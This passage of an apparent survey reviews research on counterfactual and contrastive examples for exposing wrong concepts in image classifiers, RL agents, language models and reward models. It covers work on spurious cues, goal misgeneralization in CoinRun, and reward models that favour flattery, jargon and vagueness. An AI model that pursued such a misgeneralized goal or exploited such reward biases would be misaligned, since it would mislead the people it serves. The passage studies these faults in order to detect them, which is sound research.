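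However, the people best able to judge an example may be the least likely to suspect a fault before they see the model's label. In the study by Yang and colleagues, participants were better at predicting the classifier's correct answers in categories that other people had rated as familiar, but worse at predicting its mistakes. Someone who can easily distinguish a Yorkshire terrier from a silky terrier may assume that the classifier can too.

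People can also disagree about what the model ought to do. Bell and Wang point out that moonlight and tides are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon. Moonlight does not cause tides, but it could help a model predict them. If a counterfactual showed that brighter moonlight changed such a model's prediction, a viewer who wanted a causal rule would call this a fault, but one who only wanted accurate forecasts might not.

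In other cases, nobody has yet decided what the intended concept is. The makers of a cow detector may never have considered plastic cows. Goodman argued that people justify rules of logic by adjusting the rules and their judgments about particular inferences until the two agree, a process that the philosopher John Rawls later named reflective equilibrium. Developers could use a similar process to decide whether a plastic cow should count as a cow. Such an example is useful because it exposes a gap in the intended concept, but it does not prove that the model is wrong.

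When people disagree about where a concept's boundary lies, the disagreement matters less for examples far from all of their boundaries. Suppose one person requires half of the animal to be visible to count a picture as a cow, and another requires only 30 percent. If the detector rejects a picture showing 40 percent of the animal, only the second person would call this a mistake. Both would call it a mistake if the detector rejected a picture of a whole cow on a beach.

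## Wrong concepts that examples have exposed in image classifiers and game-playing agents

Some researchers plant a fault in a model and count how often a method finds it. Others look for unknown faults, which is closer to what a developer needs but requires separate evidence that the faults are real.

### Finding planted faults

In *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations*, Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2022) trained 20 image classifiers, each on 750 photographs of five kinds of animal. In each training set, one kind of animal always appeared with the same object or in the same setting. In one set, for example, every dog was in the snow, so the classifier trained on it tended to mislabel dogs without snow.

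Their program explains a single mistake in words. It starts from a library of 170 concepts, such as snow, mirrors, stripes and blur. For each concept, it takes 100 pictures that contain the concept and 100 that don't, and finds the direction in the classifier's internal features that best separates them. Given a misclassified picture x and its correct label y, it then searches for the concept weights w that minimise

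loss(y, t(b(x) + wC)) + α|w|₁ + β|w|₂.

Here b(x) is the picture's list of internal features, C contains the concept directions, and t is the last part of the classifier, which turns features into a label. The loss is small when the classifier gives the right answer, and the other two terms favour small changes to few concepts. As with DeX, the counterfactual exists only in the internal features, so there is no edited picture to inspect.

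The program also limits each weight to realistic amounts. For example, the cow detector, s = 2a + 3g − 2.5, gives the cow on a beach, at (1, 0), a score of −0.5. Raising the grass to 0.17 would correct this mistake, but so would raising the animal to 1.25. A picture can't contain more than a whole cow, so only the change in grass is a sensible explanation.

Abid and colleagues tested each classifier on 50 misclassified photographs in which the planted cue was missing. The cue was among the program's top three concepts for 95 percent of the mistakes on average, and for more than 90 percent with most classifiers. The figure for an earlier method of the same kind was 73 percent. When the program was applied to a control classifier without a planted cue, its explanations included the same concepts only 4 percent of the time, so they depended on the classifier and not only on what the photographs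 lacked.

This is strong evidence that the method can find a cue that is in its library. When Abid and colleagues removed the planted cue from the library, the program returned related concepts, which could still be a useful hint. The method also requires a misclassified picture and its correct label, so a developer who has no photographs of dogs without snow would have no mistake to explain.

They also applied the program to two medical classifiers with no planted fault. One recognised skin conditions. Its training images of allergic contact dermatitis included 259 of the lightest skin tones but only 24 of dark skin. For 23 of its 24 mistakes on dark skin with this condition, the program listed dark skin among the three concepts whose removal would help most. The other classifier detected collapsed lungs and had been trained only on frontal X-rays. For all 150 of its mistakes on side-view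 X-rays, the program ranked the side view first.

A dermatologist and a cardiologist found these explanations plausible. But the researchers had added dark skin and side views to the library themselves, and every picture in each test had the property in question. The results confirm reasonable suspicions, but they are weaker evidence than the results from the planted cues.

Another way to identify what changed in a counterfactual is to run other classifiers on it. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations Using Counterfactual Alignment*, Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2025) generate counterfactual images for one classifier and measure how the outputs of other classifiers change. The nearest counterfactual for the cow in the pasture lowers the grass value from 0.9 to 0.39, so the output of a reliable grass classifier would fall sharply. For the better detector, 4.9a + 0.1g − 2.5, the nearest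 counterfactual is at about (0.49, 0.89), and the grass classifier would hardly respond because the grass value has barely changed.

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on classifiers they had built with known faults. An earlier version of the paper, *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (2023), explains that they added classifiers together so that the combined classifier was certain to respond to an irrelevant attribute. The method detected these faults. It also detected less reliance on spurious features in classifiers trained with three methods designed to reduce that reliance.

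The 2023 version also reports that a classifier does not always use an attribute that is correlated with its label in the training data, and can rely on one that is not. Checking the training data for correlations is therefore not enough to find out what a model has learned.

Alignment between two classifiers can have other causes. If the generator always removes grass along with cows, the grass classifier will respond to both detectors' counterfactuals. The grass classifier may also partly recognise cows, which would make a good cow detector look suspicious.

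### Counting which edits flip the label

A single counterfactual may be unrepresentative, and looking through thousands is tedious. Hinns and Martens (2024), in *Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables*, summarise many counterfactuals in a table. One model divides each image into named segments, such as "rock" or "person". A program blurs, recolours or replaces one segment at a time and reruns the classifier. The table shows how often editing each kind of segment changed the classifier's label.

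They tried this on a dataset whose makers had deliberately chosen only climbing photographs with natural rock for training. Their classifier was 99.4 percent accurate on the training images but only 21.4 percent accurate on test images with different surroundings. Rock accounted for 46.2 percent of the label changes for climbing, followed by trees at 11.7 percent. They could therefore identify the rock as the likely problem from the table, without using the test images.

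A rarer cue was harder to find. Hinns and Martens added watermarks to 10 percent of the horse pictures in a set of horses and zebras, or about 5 percent of all the pictures. Removing a watermark changed the label 24.5 percent of the time, so watermarks accounted for a label change in only about 1.2 percent of all the pictures (0.05 × 0.245), fewer than trees, grass and four other kinds of segment. Watermarks ranked first only when the researchers divided the number of label changes for each kind of segment by the number of times it appeared, and banners were close behind at 23.8 percent. Testing a classifier trained without the watermarks would show how many labels change because of the editing alone.

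Hinns and Martens also looked for a cue that nobody had planted. They took ImageNet photographs of rowing boats and had an image generator replace the water with grass. A standard ResNet-50 changed its label for about 70 percent of the edited areas of river or sea. This suggests that the network relies heavily on water, but the edits sometimes changed more than the water. In one picture, the generator altered the rowers' faces and wrote text across the grass.

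### Auditing skin-cancer classifiers

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues audited five prominent dermatology classifiers without planting any flaws in them. A generative model altered photographs of skin to change each classifier's output, and physicians described the differences in medical terms. Medical training helps here because someone without it might notice that a mole had become darker and patchier but not know whether this should matter.

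The audit found that the classifiers use some of the same evidence as dermatologists, such as the pattern of pigment in a lesion. The classifiers also responded to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. Earlier work had not reported these responses, and they may be undesirable. Colour balance depends partly on the camera and the lighting, so a classifier that uses it could give different answers for two photographs of the same mole.

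"May be undesirable" is suitably cautious, because the texture of the surrounding skin could carry real information, for instance about sun damage. Physicians have to decide whether it belongs in the intended concept. Their descriptions also don't rule out that the generator changed the skin texture for reasons unrelated to the classifier. Colour balance is easier to check, because ordinary software can shift the colours of a real photograph without changing anything else.

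*More than skin deep* (2024), an account from the lead researcher's department, the Allen School, describes the audit as a way to learn where classifiers use clinically significant factors and where they go wrong. Stanford HAI, which also described the work, expects the approach to work in radiology and pathology. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (2026) introduces MoPaDi, a similar tool for pathology, and warns that confirmation bias can lead people who use heat maps to overestimate a classifier.

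### Searching ImageNet for features that are enough on their own

The largest search for unknown faults, *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022), used synthesised images and real photographs instead of counterfactuals. The paper calls a spurious feature harmful if it is enough to make the classifier assign a label when no object of that class is in the picture. Pasture would be a harmful feature if the cow detector labelled an empty pasture "cow".

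Maximising the score for a whole class often produces a typical member, which hides the fault. Neuhaus and colleagues avoided this by dividing each class into parts:

1. They took a network's last internal features for all the training images of a class, and multiplied them by the weights for that class. Principal component analysis then found the main ways in which these images differ. For hummingbirds, one component separated the photographs with a bird feeder from the rest.
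2. For each component, a program started from a plain grey image and changed it to maximise that component's contribution to the class score. It kept the ten components whose images the network assigned to the class most confidently.
3. A researcher looked at each synthesised image, the five training photographs with the highest values for the component, and heat maps for all six. The researcher marked the component as spurious if the images consistently showed something other than the class object and the heat maps highlighted it.

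The search required a network trained to resist faint noise, because an ordinary one would produce meaningless patterns in the second step. The labelling took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all 1,000 classes. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features remained, in 233 classes. The network associated graffiti with freight cars, eucalyptus leaves with koalas, and jets of water with fireboats.

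To confirm these findings, Neuhaus and colleagues searched nine million other photographs for ones with the feature but not the object. They found bird feeders without hummingbirds and graffiti without freight cars, and all four networks they tested gave these photographs the wrong label. Three of the four were ordinary networks that had not been used to find the features. This is much better evidence than a synthesised image, because the photographs are real and anyone can see the mistake. It also suggests that the fault comes from the shared training data, whereas most metamers depend on the quirks of one network.

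To compare models, they then collected 75 such photographs for each of 100 features and measured the probability that a model gives a higher class score to a real member of the class than to a photograph with only the spurious feature. A perfect model would get 1, and a model that could not distinguish the two would get 0.5. The noise-resistant network averaged 0.63. Ordinary networks trained only on ImageNet did better, with example scores from 0.80 to 0.88, and models with much larger training sets mostly reached about 0.88 to 0.93. Flagpoles and bookshops remained difficult even for the models with larger training sets.

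The researchers kept a photograph only if at least two of the four networks had mislabelled it, so these figures don't measure how often a bird feeder causes a mistake in normal use. The collection shows that these mistakes happen and allows a rough comparison between models.

More recently, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, used a classifier's weights to search for wrong concepts. They started with CLIP, which represents images and words in the same space. They set each class's initial weights to CLIP's representation of the class name, trained the weights on ImageNet, and looked for unrelated concepts that had ended up close to the new weights. The weights for "fire truck", for example, had moved towards firemen. This search needs no misclassified pictures, so it can find faults that the validation data don't expose.

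Păduraru and colleagues confirmed the result with generated images. Their classifier correctly labelled all 1,000 images made from the prompt "a photo of a peafowl". With the prompt "firemen and a peafowl", it was right 5.3 percent of the time and labelled the image "fire truck" 93.4 percent of the time. An effect this large is hard to dismiss, but the images with firemen might also include part of a fire truck or show a smaller peafowl. Real photographs of firemen without a truck, chosen the way Neuhaus and colleagues chose theirs, would be a cleaner test.

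### Repairing a model to test the diagnosis

If examples have correctly identified a fault, they should also help to remove it. Neuhaus and colleagues tried this by subtracting the spurious components' positive contributions from each class score, without retraining. The noise-resistant network's average on their collection rose from 0.63 to 0.76, and its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by 0.6 percentage points. Part of this gain was guaranteed because they had used the same components to find the test photographs. Other networks gained less, often under 0.01.

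Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, use counterfactuals to repair classifiers. In their method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, a program generates counterfactuals for the training images, and a teacher decides whether each one belongs to the new class. If the teacher disagrees with the classifier, the method adds the counterfactual to the training data with its original label and retrains the classifier. For the cow in the pasture, one counterfactual is the whole cow on 16 percent grass. The detector rejects it, but the teacher would say it is still a cow. A detector trained on many pictures like this can't rely as much on grass.

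In four of the five datasets, a misleading feature matched the label in 98 percent of the 1,000 images. The fifth contains microscope images of ovarian follicles, where the misleading feature, size, occurs naturally. Growing follicles tend to be larger than dormant ones, but the classifier should distinguish them by their layers of cells. The table gives the average accuracy over four equally weighted groups, one for each combination of label and misleading feature. A classifier that uses only the misleading feature would score about 50 percent.

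| What the classifier should recognise | Misleading feature | Before repair | After repair with counterfactuals | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 51.1% | 94.5% | 78.6% |
| Smile | Opacity of a watermark | 51.3% | 79.6% | 68.7% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7% | 79.1% | 77.5% |
| Cancer in tissue | Hospital that made the image | 55.3% | 78.7% | 81.3% |
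| Growing follicle | Size of the follicle | 65.9% | 83.9% | 79.8% |

The competing repair methods that use group labels had an advantage, because the researchers' labels identified which images contained the misleading feature. In new counterfactuals generated after the repair, the program changed the mouth instead of the watermark, and the cells inside the follicle instead of its size.

But the teacher in nearly all these experiments was a program, usually a second classifier trained on data without the misleading correlation, so it had information that the first classifier lacked. A person was the teacher only for the coloured squares, with a weaker correlation and a single round of repair. That worked too, though the program did slightly better. The task was easy, since anyone can see whether a small square is bright or dark. Judging thousands of follicles would take an expert a lot of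 time, and Bender and colleagues acknowledge that human teachers are impractical on a large scale.

The gain could therefore come from the teacher's extra knowledge rather than from finding the fault. Bender and colleagues tried a teacher that answered at random, which ruined the classifier. This shows that the labels matter, but not that the images have to be counterfactuals. A more useful comparison is a method that adds images from the same diffusion model without directing them at the classifier's decision boundary. It raised accuracy to only 54.9 percent for the squares and 63.1 percent for smiles, and made no difference on the other three datasets. However, no teacher had corrected those labels, so the ideal control would have the same teacher label the undirected images.

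The choice of counterfactual method also mattered. When Bender and colleagues used DiME, accuracy stayed at 51.1 percent for the squares and fell to 48.4 percent for the cancer images. A developer who used DiME on these classifiers might well have missed the fault. Bender and colleagues' own generator uses a smoothed copy of the classifier to avoid invisible changes, and it prevents later counterfactuals for an image from changing the same feature again.

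The repair works, which is slightly surprising because the diffusion model learned from the same biased images as the classifier. But the watermark is in a corner, away from the mouth, so the model can plausibly learn to draw the two independently even if they usually appear together. Features that overlap may be harder to separate.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compared five repair methods on nine versions of these datasets. Repair with counterfactuals gave the best average accuracy on six of the nine. On one version of the cancer data, accuracy stayed at 75.4 percent after the repair, and accuracy on the worst group fell from 42.1 to 36.2 percent. On the follicle data, it beat a simple method that retrains the last layer on balanced data by only 1.2 points, which could easily be chance with about 150 test images. The *Reproducibility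 study* shares both its authors with the 2025 paper and again used a program as the teacher, so the method still lacks an independent test with human experts.

The study's results on finding faults are more discouraging. Most repair methods need to know which training images contain the misleading feature, so the researchers tried to identify those images with SpRAy, a program that groups heat maps by similarity. It worked reliably only for the coloured squares. Only 20 percent of the images it identified as unsmiling faces with an opaque watermark were correct, and it produced no usable groups for blond hair. It also found two features that nobody had planted: a black bar across some of the tissue images and the background colour in portraits. The researchers did not pursue these because they had no correct labels to test them against.

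A fault can also arise by chance when one class has few examples. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, consider an irrelevant yes-or-no feature that is present in half of all images. The probability that it has the same value in all n examples of a rare class is 2^(1−n). With five examples this is about 6 percent, so out of 1,000 such independent features, about 62 should have the same value in all five. Images from the common class can show that these features are irrelevant, but adding more of these images had diminishing returns.

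Repairing the classifiers with counterfactuals, using a program as the teacher, improved most of them. For example, with 100 smiling faces and 1,000 others, the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 77.6 to 89.6 percent. The gains were smaller for the cancer images and disappeared in one setting.

### Agents that pursue the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. It can learn the wrong concept of its goal, just as a classifier can learn the wrong concept of a cow. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) demonstrates this with CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs past obstacles to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agents still avoided the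 obstacles but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

Moving the coin, like taking the grass away from the cow, separates two features that always went together in training and changes nothing else. The failure counts as goal misgeneralization because the agent kept its skills. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made the failure less common.

The test succeeded because the researchers already suspected that position mattered. It doesn't show whether the agent learned to reach the wall at the end or just to keep moving right. Levels with the wall on the left would help distinguish the two.

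In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) use a generator to create counterfactual game screens. It redraws a screen so that the agent chooses a different action, changing the screen as little as possible. They trained a flawed Space Invaders agent that could not see its own ship, and asked non-experts in machine learning to identify the flawed agent. Participants did better with the generated screens than with the most similar real screens or with no explanation.

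This planted fault was fairly simple. A wrong goal is harder to detect from a single action. If the coin and the end of the level are both to the right, an agent pursuing either one will move right. A screen with the coin on the left is informative if the agent still moves right, but a search for a *different* action would skip it because the action hasn't changed. The search might instead add an obstacle that makes the agent jump, which a good agent would do too. The useful example for this fault is a semifactual, in which the coin moves and the action stays the same.

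Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) asked whether counterfactual screens can reveal an agent's strategy. Their method, *GANterfactual-RL*, groups screens by the action the agent chose and trains an image-translation network, StarGAN, to turn a screen from one group into a screen from another. In a user study, participants tried to work out the strategies of several Ms. Pac-Man agents trained on different rewards. They did best with screens from this method and less well with those from Olson and colleagues' method.

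That is encouraging, because understanding a strategy requires more than noticing that something is wrong. But StarGAN learns what the screens in each group look like, so it may change features that merely accompany an action. If an agent usually moves left when few pellets remain, the generator might remove pellets even if they don't affect the agent's choice. As with image classifiers, we could test this by editing only the pellets and running the agent again.

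Another option is to examine the reward function directly. Developers sometimes train a reward function on human behaviour or feedback and then use it to train an agent or a language model, so a fault in the reward function can become a fault in the agent's goal. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Siebert, 2024) shows part of an agent's path next to an alternative path, with the reward for each. Suppose a reward function for CoinRun gives more reward for running past the coin to the wall than for stopping at the coin. Someone who saw these two paths and their rewards could tell that the function was wrong before using it to train an agent.

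Wehner and colleagues' program searches for pairs of paths that score well on six measures of quality, such as how similar the paths are. To test these explanations, they trained a model on them as a stand-in for a human viewer. The model got better at predicting the rewards for new paths, including unusual ones, although it learned the reward function imperfectly. They did not use it to judge whether the function rewarded the right thing.

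## Counterfactual and equivalent inputs for language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The smallest possible edit inserts, deletes or replaces a whole token, so a reader can normally see what changed, unlike the faint noise that can be decisive in an image. But a program can't follow the gradient in tiny steps, as it can when adjusting pixels, because no text lies partway between "a dull film" and "a lively film". Any edit may also alter the meaning, and the number of words changed doesn't show by how much. Inserting "not" into "The film was good" reverses its meaning, while "I enjoyed the movie" means almost the same as the original despite sharing only the word "the".

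Researchers disagree about how to measure the distance between two texts. Edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other, so it puts a sentence very close to its negation. Semantic similarity compares the embeddings that a second model computes for the two texts, so it depends on what that model treats as similar.

### Pairs that people write

Early studies relied on people to judge how far a counterfactual could depart from the original text. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to revise film reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One editor changed "worst" to "wildest" in a description of a sports movie scene and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

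Two people revised each review, and the places they changed overlapped by only 25.5 percent on average, ranging from 41.6 percent for the shortest reviews to 16.2 percent for the longest. People following the same instructions evidently disagree about what the smallest change is.

A small neural network trained on the original reviews correctly classified 79.3 percent of original test reviews but only 55.7 percent of revised ones. This suggests it relied on words that tend to appear in good or bad reviews without expressing an opinion, such as the film's genre. But a network trained only on revised reviews scored 89.1 percent on revised reviews and 62.5 percent on originals, so the editors' habits may account for part of the first network's drop. Training on both kinds gave 81.7 percent on originals and 92.0 percent on revised reviews.

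Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, used human edits for testing instead of training. A contrast set for an input x is a sample of nearby inputs with their correct labels,

{(x′, y′) : d(x, x′) < ε},

where experts decide what counts as near. Most of the edits change the correct label. In a sentence about an astronaut's career, for example, replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order of two events. A model is consistent on a set if it gets every member right. This is a strict standard, since a model that was right about each of four versions 90 percent of the time, independently, would be consistent on only 66 percent of the sets.

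The edits in a contrast set change the correct answer, whereas a counterfactual edit changes the model's answer. A model often fails a contrast set by giving the same answer to two texts that need different ones, which means it wrongly treats them as equivalent. Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets, and the models' performance fell by up to 25 percent. They recommend writing the edits without running a model, so that the test isn't tailored to one model's quirks. They also note that a contrast set can show that a model's decision boundary is wrong but cannot confirm that it is right, because nobody can label every nearby text.

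Human edits are expensive. Kaushik and colleagues' revisions took about five minutes per review, and the project paid its workers $10,778 in total. Language models can write edits much faster. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, used a language model to write counterfactuals with larger edits, and in some settings these improved a sentiment classifier more than human edits did. Larger edits may make better training data, but they make it harder to tell which change flipped the label.

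### Asking a model for its own counterfactuals

Large language models can classify an input and also write an edited version of it, so a user can ask the model for a counterfactual. The answer is a prediction that the model would classify the edited input differently. Running the model on the edited input in a new conversation shows whether the prediction was correct.

Checking that the edit is minimal is harder, as with other counterfactuals. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) avoids this difficulty by using small tables described in words. In one task, a model reads a house's floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and decides whether the price is above $1.5 million. There are only 1,600 possible houses, so the researchers ran seven models on all of them and obtained each model's complete decision boundary. They did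 the same for predicting income from age and education, and heart disease from four facts about a patient.

They measured distance as the average change per feature, with each change divided by that feature's range:

d(z, z′) = (1/p) Σ |zₖ − z′ₖ| / rangeₖ.

The excess distance of a counterfactual is its distance from the original input minus the distance from the original to the nearest input with the other label. Suppose a house has 2,000 square feet, three bedrooms, two bathrooms and two floors, and the model's label changes at 3,000 square feet. Adding 1,000 square feet gives a counterfactual at a distance of 0.03. The largest house in the table, with 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors, is at a distance of 0.67, so its excess distance is 0.64.

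Mayne and colleagues first asked each model to revise the input so that its answer would change. In a separate continuation of the conversation, they asked for the smallest such revision and explained the distance formula to the model. The table gives the results for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025.

| Task | Label flipped, free edits | Average excess distance | Label flipped, minimal edits | Average excess distance when flipped |
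|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 100% | 0.16 | 49.6% | 0.02 |
| House price | 100% | 0.42 | 40.3% | 0.01 |
| Heart disease | 100% | 0.50 | 31.8% | 0.02 |

Without a request for small edits, o3 overshot its decision boundary by 16 to 50 percent of the span of the data. When the target was a price above $1.5 million, it returned the largest possible house 46 percent of the time. Such an answer is valid, but the user learns almost nothing from it about where the boundary lies. With such a request, most edits stopped short of the boundary. This error is worse, because a patient might believe that a slightly lower blood pressure would change the model's assessment when it would not. No model found the exact nearest counterfactual for more than 32 percent of the inputs in any task.

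Mayne and colleagues tested several possible causes of these failures. The most likely is that the models did not try to predict their own answers. The researchers found no such attempt in 30 written reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 70B. A prompt that required one raised that model's success on houses only from 21.4 to 23.3 percent. Unstable answers were not the main cause. When the researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4 percent of its failed edits still failed under every wording. Arithmetic was not the problem for the strongest models either, since o3 always picked the closest of four houses. Newer models might do better.

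A valid but distant edit can still be useful, because a program could undo its changes one at a time and rerun the model after each, as DiCE does to make counterfactuals sparser. With a table this small, the program could find the nearest counterfactual without prompting the model to propose an edit.

### Counterfactuals for ordinary text

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) got a more favourable result with ordinary text in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They tested ten open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The two tasks were to label film reviews as positive or negative and to decide whether a statement follows from a short text. Each model labelled an input, edited it to get the opposite label, and then labelled the edited version.

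Larger models flipped their own labels much more often. On film reviews, the average rate rose from 4 percent for the smallest Llama model to 89 percent for the largest. Across all settings, the rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size, although the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model did no better on average than the 32-billion one. Some of the increase may reflect basic competence, since a very small model may be unable to rewrite a review as instructed.

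The researchers also compared three ways of prompting. A model could receive only the label to reverse, see the earlier conversation as well, or first list the words responsible for its label and then change only those. Their sample review shows how this last method affects the edit:

| Version | Text | Closeness |
|---|---|---|
| Original | The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience. | 1 |
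| Plain prompt | The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising. | 0.36 |
| Words listed first | The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and managed to engage the audience. | 0.73 |

Closeness here is 1 minus the ratio of word edits to the length of the longer text. The plain edit requires seven changes and the other requires three.

Listing the words first gave the closest edits in 15 of 20 combinations of model and task. It also gave the greatest overlap with words that human annotators had marked as evidence in 15 of the 20. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that this prompt makes explanations look more human but less faithful to the model. Their results only partly support the claim about faithfulness. Listing the words first flipped fewer labels than keeping the conversation in 13 of the 20 combinations, but compared with the plain prompt it flipped more in 11 and fewer in 9.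 The conclusion fits the three largest Qwen models best, since listing the words first flipped fewer of their labels than either alternative on both tasks.

### Why the two studies disagree

Differences between the models explain little of the gap. Llama 3.3 70B's minimal edits to the tables flipped its label only 10 to 25 percent of the time. For Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier model of the same size, edits to texts did so 82 to 96 percent of the time.

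The difference between the tasks is a better explanation. A model can do well on reviews without predicting anything specific to itself, because anyone who speaks English can guess that replacing "dull" with "engaging" will make almost any competent classifier label a review positive. The price at which a house counts as expensive depends on the particular model and can't be guessed from general knowledge of language.

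The measures also differ. Suppose a model scores "dull" at −2, "fine" at −0.1, "decent" at 0.5 and "brilliant" at 3, and labels a review positive above 0. Replacing "dull" with either "decent" or "brilliant" changes one word, so both edits have the same edit distance. By the standard Mayne and colleagues used, "brilliant" would raise the score far more than necessary. Kalyvas and colleagues acknowledge that their measure tracks only how much of the original text survives, not whether a smaller change would work. Their edits are therefore closer to the free edits in the table experiment, where all of Llama 3.3 70B's free edits flipped its label.

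So the studies are compatible. Large models can usually write an edit that clearly crosses their boundary, but those that Mayne and colleagues tested were poor at locating it. To find a wrong concept, we would also want to know whether a model's edits reveal features that people don't expect. If a classifier relied on the word "horror" to label reviews negative, a model that edited the opinions and left "horror" alone could produce a valid counterfactual that hid the fault. Its edits would also overlap well with human evidence, so a high overlap can occur even when the edits hide a fault. Neither study tested this by planting a fault.

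Such edits can expose a fault, as in an illustrative exchange from Kalyvas and colleagues. The model answers that "A dog is chasing a ball across a grassy field" follows from "An animal is running outside." This is wrong, because the animal might not be a dog. The model's counterfactual changes "animal" to "cat", and its answer becomes no. The edit changes the model's answer even though the correct answer is no both times. This suggests that the model accepts statements that merely don't contradict the text.

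### Do self-explanations help people predict a model?

A model can also explain an answer in ordinary prose. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested such explanations with counterfactual questions. The 28 participants saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted GPT-4's answer to an altered question, first without its explanation and then with it.

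People's prediction accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. This gain of about 14 correct predictions in 700 could be due to chance. But their average confidence in their predictions rose substantially, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question. In other cases they were persuasive but misleading. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous.

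Hong and Roth also had language models make the predictions. Explanations raised a weaker model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points and a stronger model's by about 15. On the questions people answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60 percent of the time, so a model is a poor substitute for a human participant here.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports more optimistic results. A separate model predicted how each model in the study would answer related questions, and self-explanations improved its predictions for every one. The paper also reports that models benefit from information about themselves that an outside observer lacks. These results are evidence against dismissing self-explanations altogether, but they don't show that people can use the information.

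### Pairs that expose a reward model's preferences

Reward models are the learned reward functions that developers use to train language models. A reward model gives a score to a response, and it usually learns from pairs of responses that people have ranked. It treats the difference between two scores as a preference,

P(first response preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂)),

so a lead of one point means a probability of 73 percent.

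Researchers can find out what a reward model's scores depend on by comparing two responses that differ in one respect. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) does this for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. In one example, about the health benefits of regular exercise, the plain response is "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight." The second version says that physical activity "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" and "promotes adipocyte lipolysis for BMI normalization". If a reward model scores the second version higher but people don't prefer it, jargon is probably raising the score.

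"Probably" is necessary because the pair is not perfectly minimal. The jargon version has 15 words and the plain one 9, so a preference for length could produce the same result. Rewriting can also introduce unintended changes. Bharadwaj and colleagues reduce this second problem by rewriting twice. A language model adds the feature to a response, then removes it, and they compare the two rewritten versions. Any general effect of rewriting should then be similar in both.

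Each of the 100 pairs per feature received three human judgements. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 percent of the pairs on average, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. For lists, the models preferred the list version 89.5 percent of the time but disagreed with people on only about 15 percent of the pairs, because people usually preferred lists too. A strong preference for a feature is therefore not enough to show that a reward model has learned the wrong concept.

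The models may have learned some of these preferences from their training data. When only one of two responses contained jargon, the people who ranked them had chosen the one with jargon 54.4 percent of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues then trained the models on new pairs in which the worse response had the unwanted feature. Average disagreement fell to 32.5 percent, with the largest improvements for vagueness and jargon. Disagreement rose from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for flattery and from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for lists. Before this training, the models' preference for these two features had been no stronger than people's, so the training overcorrected it.

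Later studies test more surface features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) tests exclamation marks, bold text and the number of paragraphs. *DynaCF* (2026) describes a test that rewrites the preferred response in a neutral style, keeps the content, and measures the change in its lead over the rejected response. If the rejected response then scores higher, the original ranking was due to style alone.

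All of these tests require someone to think of the feature first. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to propose reasons for a reward model's preference in its own words. A program tests each proposal by adding the trait given as the reason to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one, which should lower its score. The explainer then trains on which reasons passed.

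Even after this training, at most 48 percent of the proposed reasons passed both tests, compared with 35 to 38 percent for GPT-4o without the training, depending on the reward model. Some reasons may have failed because the rewriting was poor, but the results are still a good reason to test every explanation that merely sounds right. They are also a reason to test in both directions. With the best explainer, 65 percent of the reasons passed when the program added the trait, so many would have looked correct if that had been the only test.

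### Different prompts have different internal states

Image networks can treat very different pictures as equivalent, but language models almost never do this with prompts in the strictest sense. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that two different prompts almost certainly produce different internal states at the last token, which the model uses to predict the next token. The result covers the usual decoder-only design.

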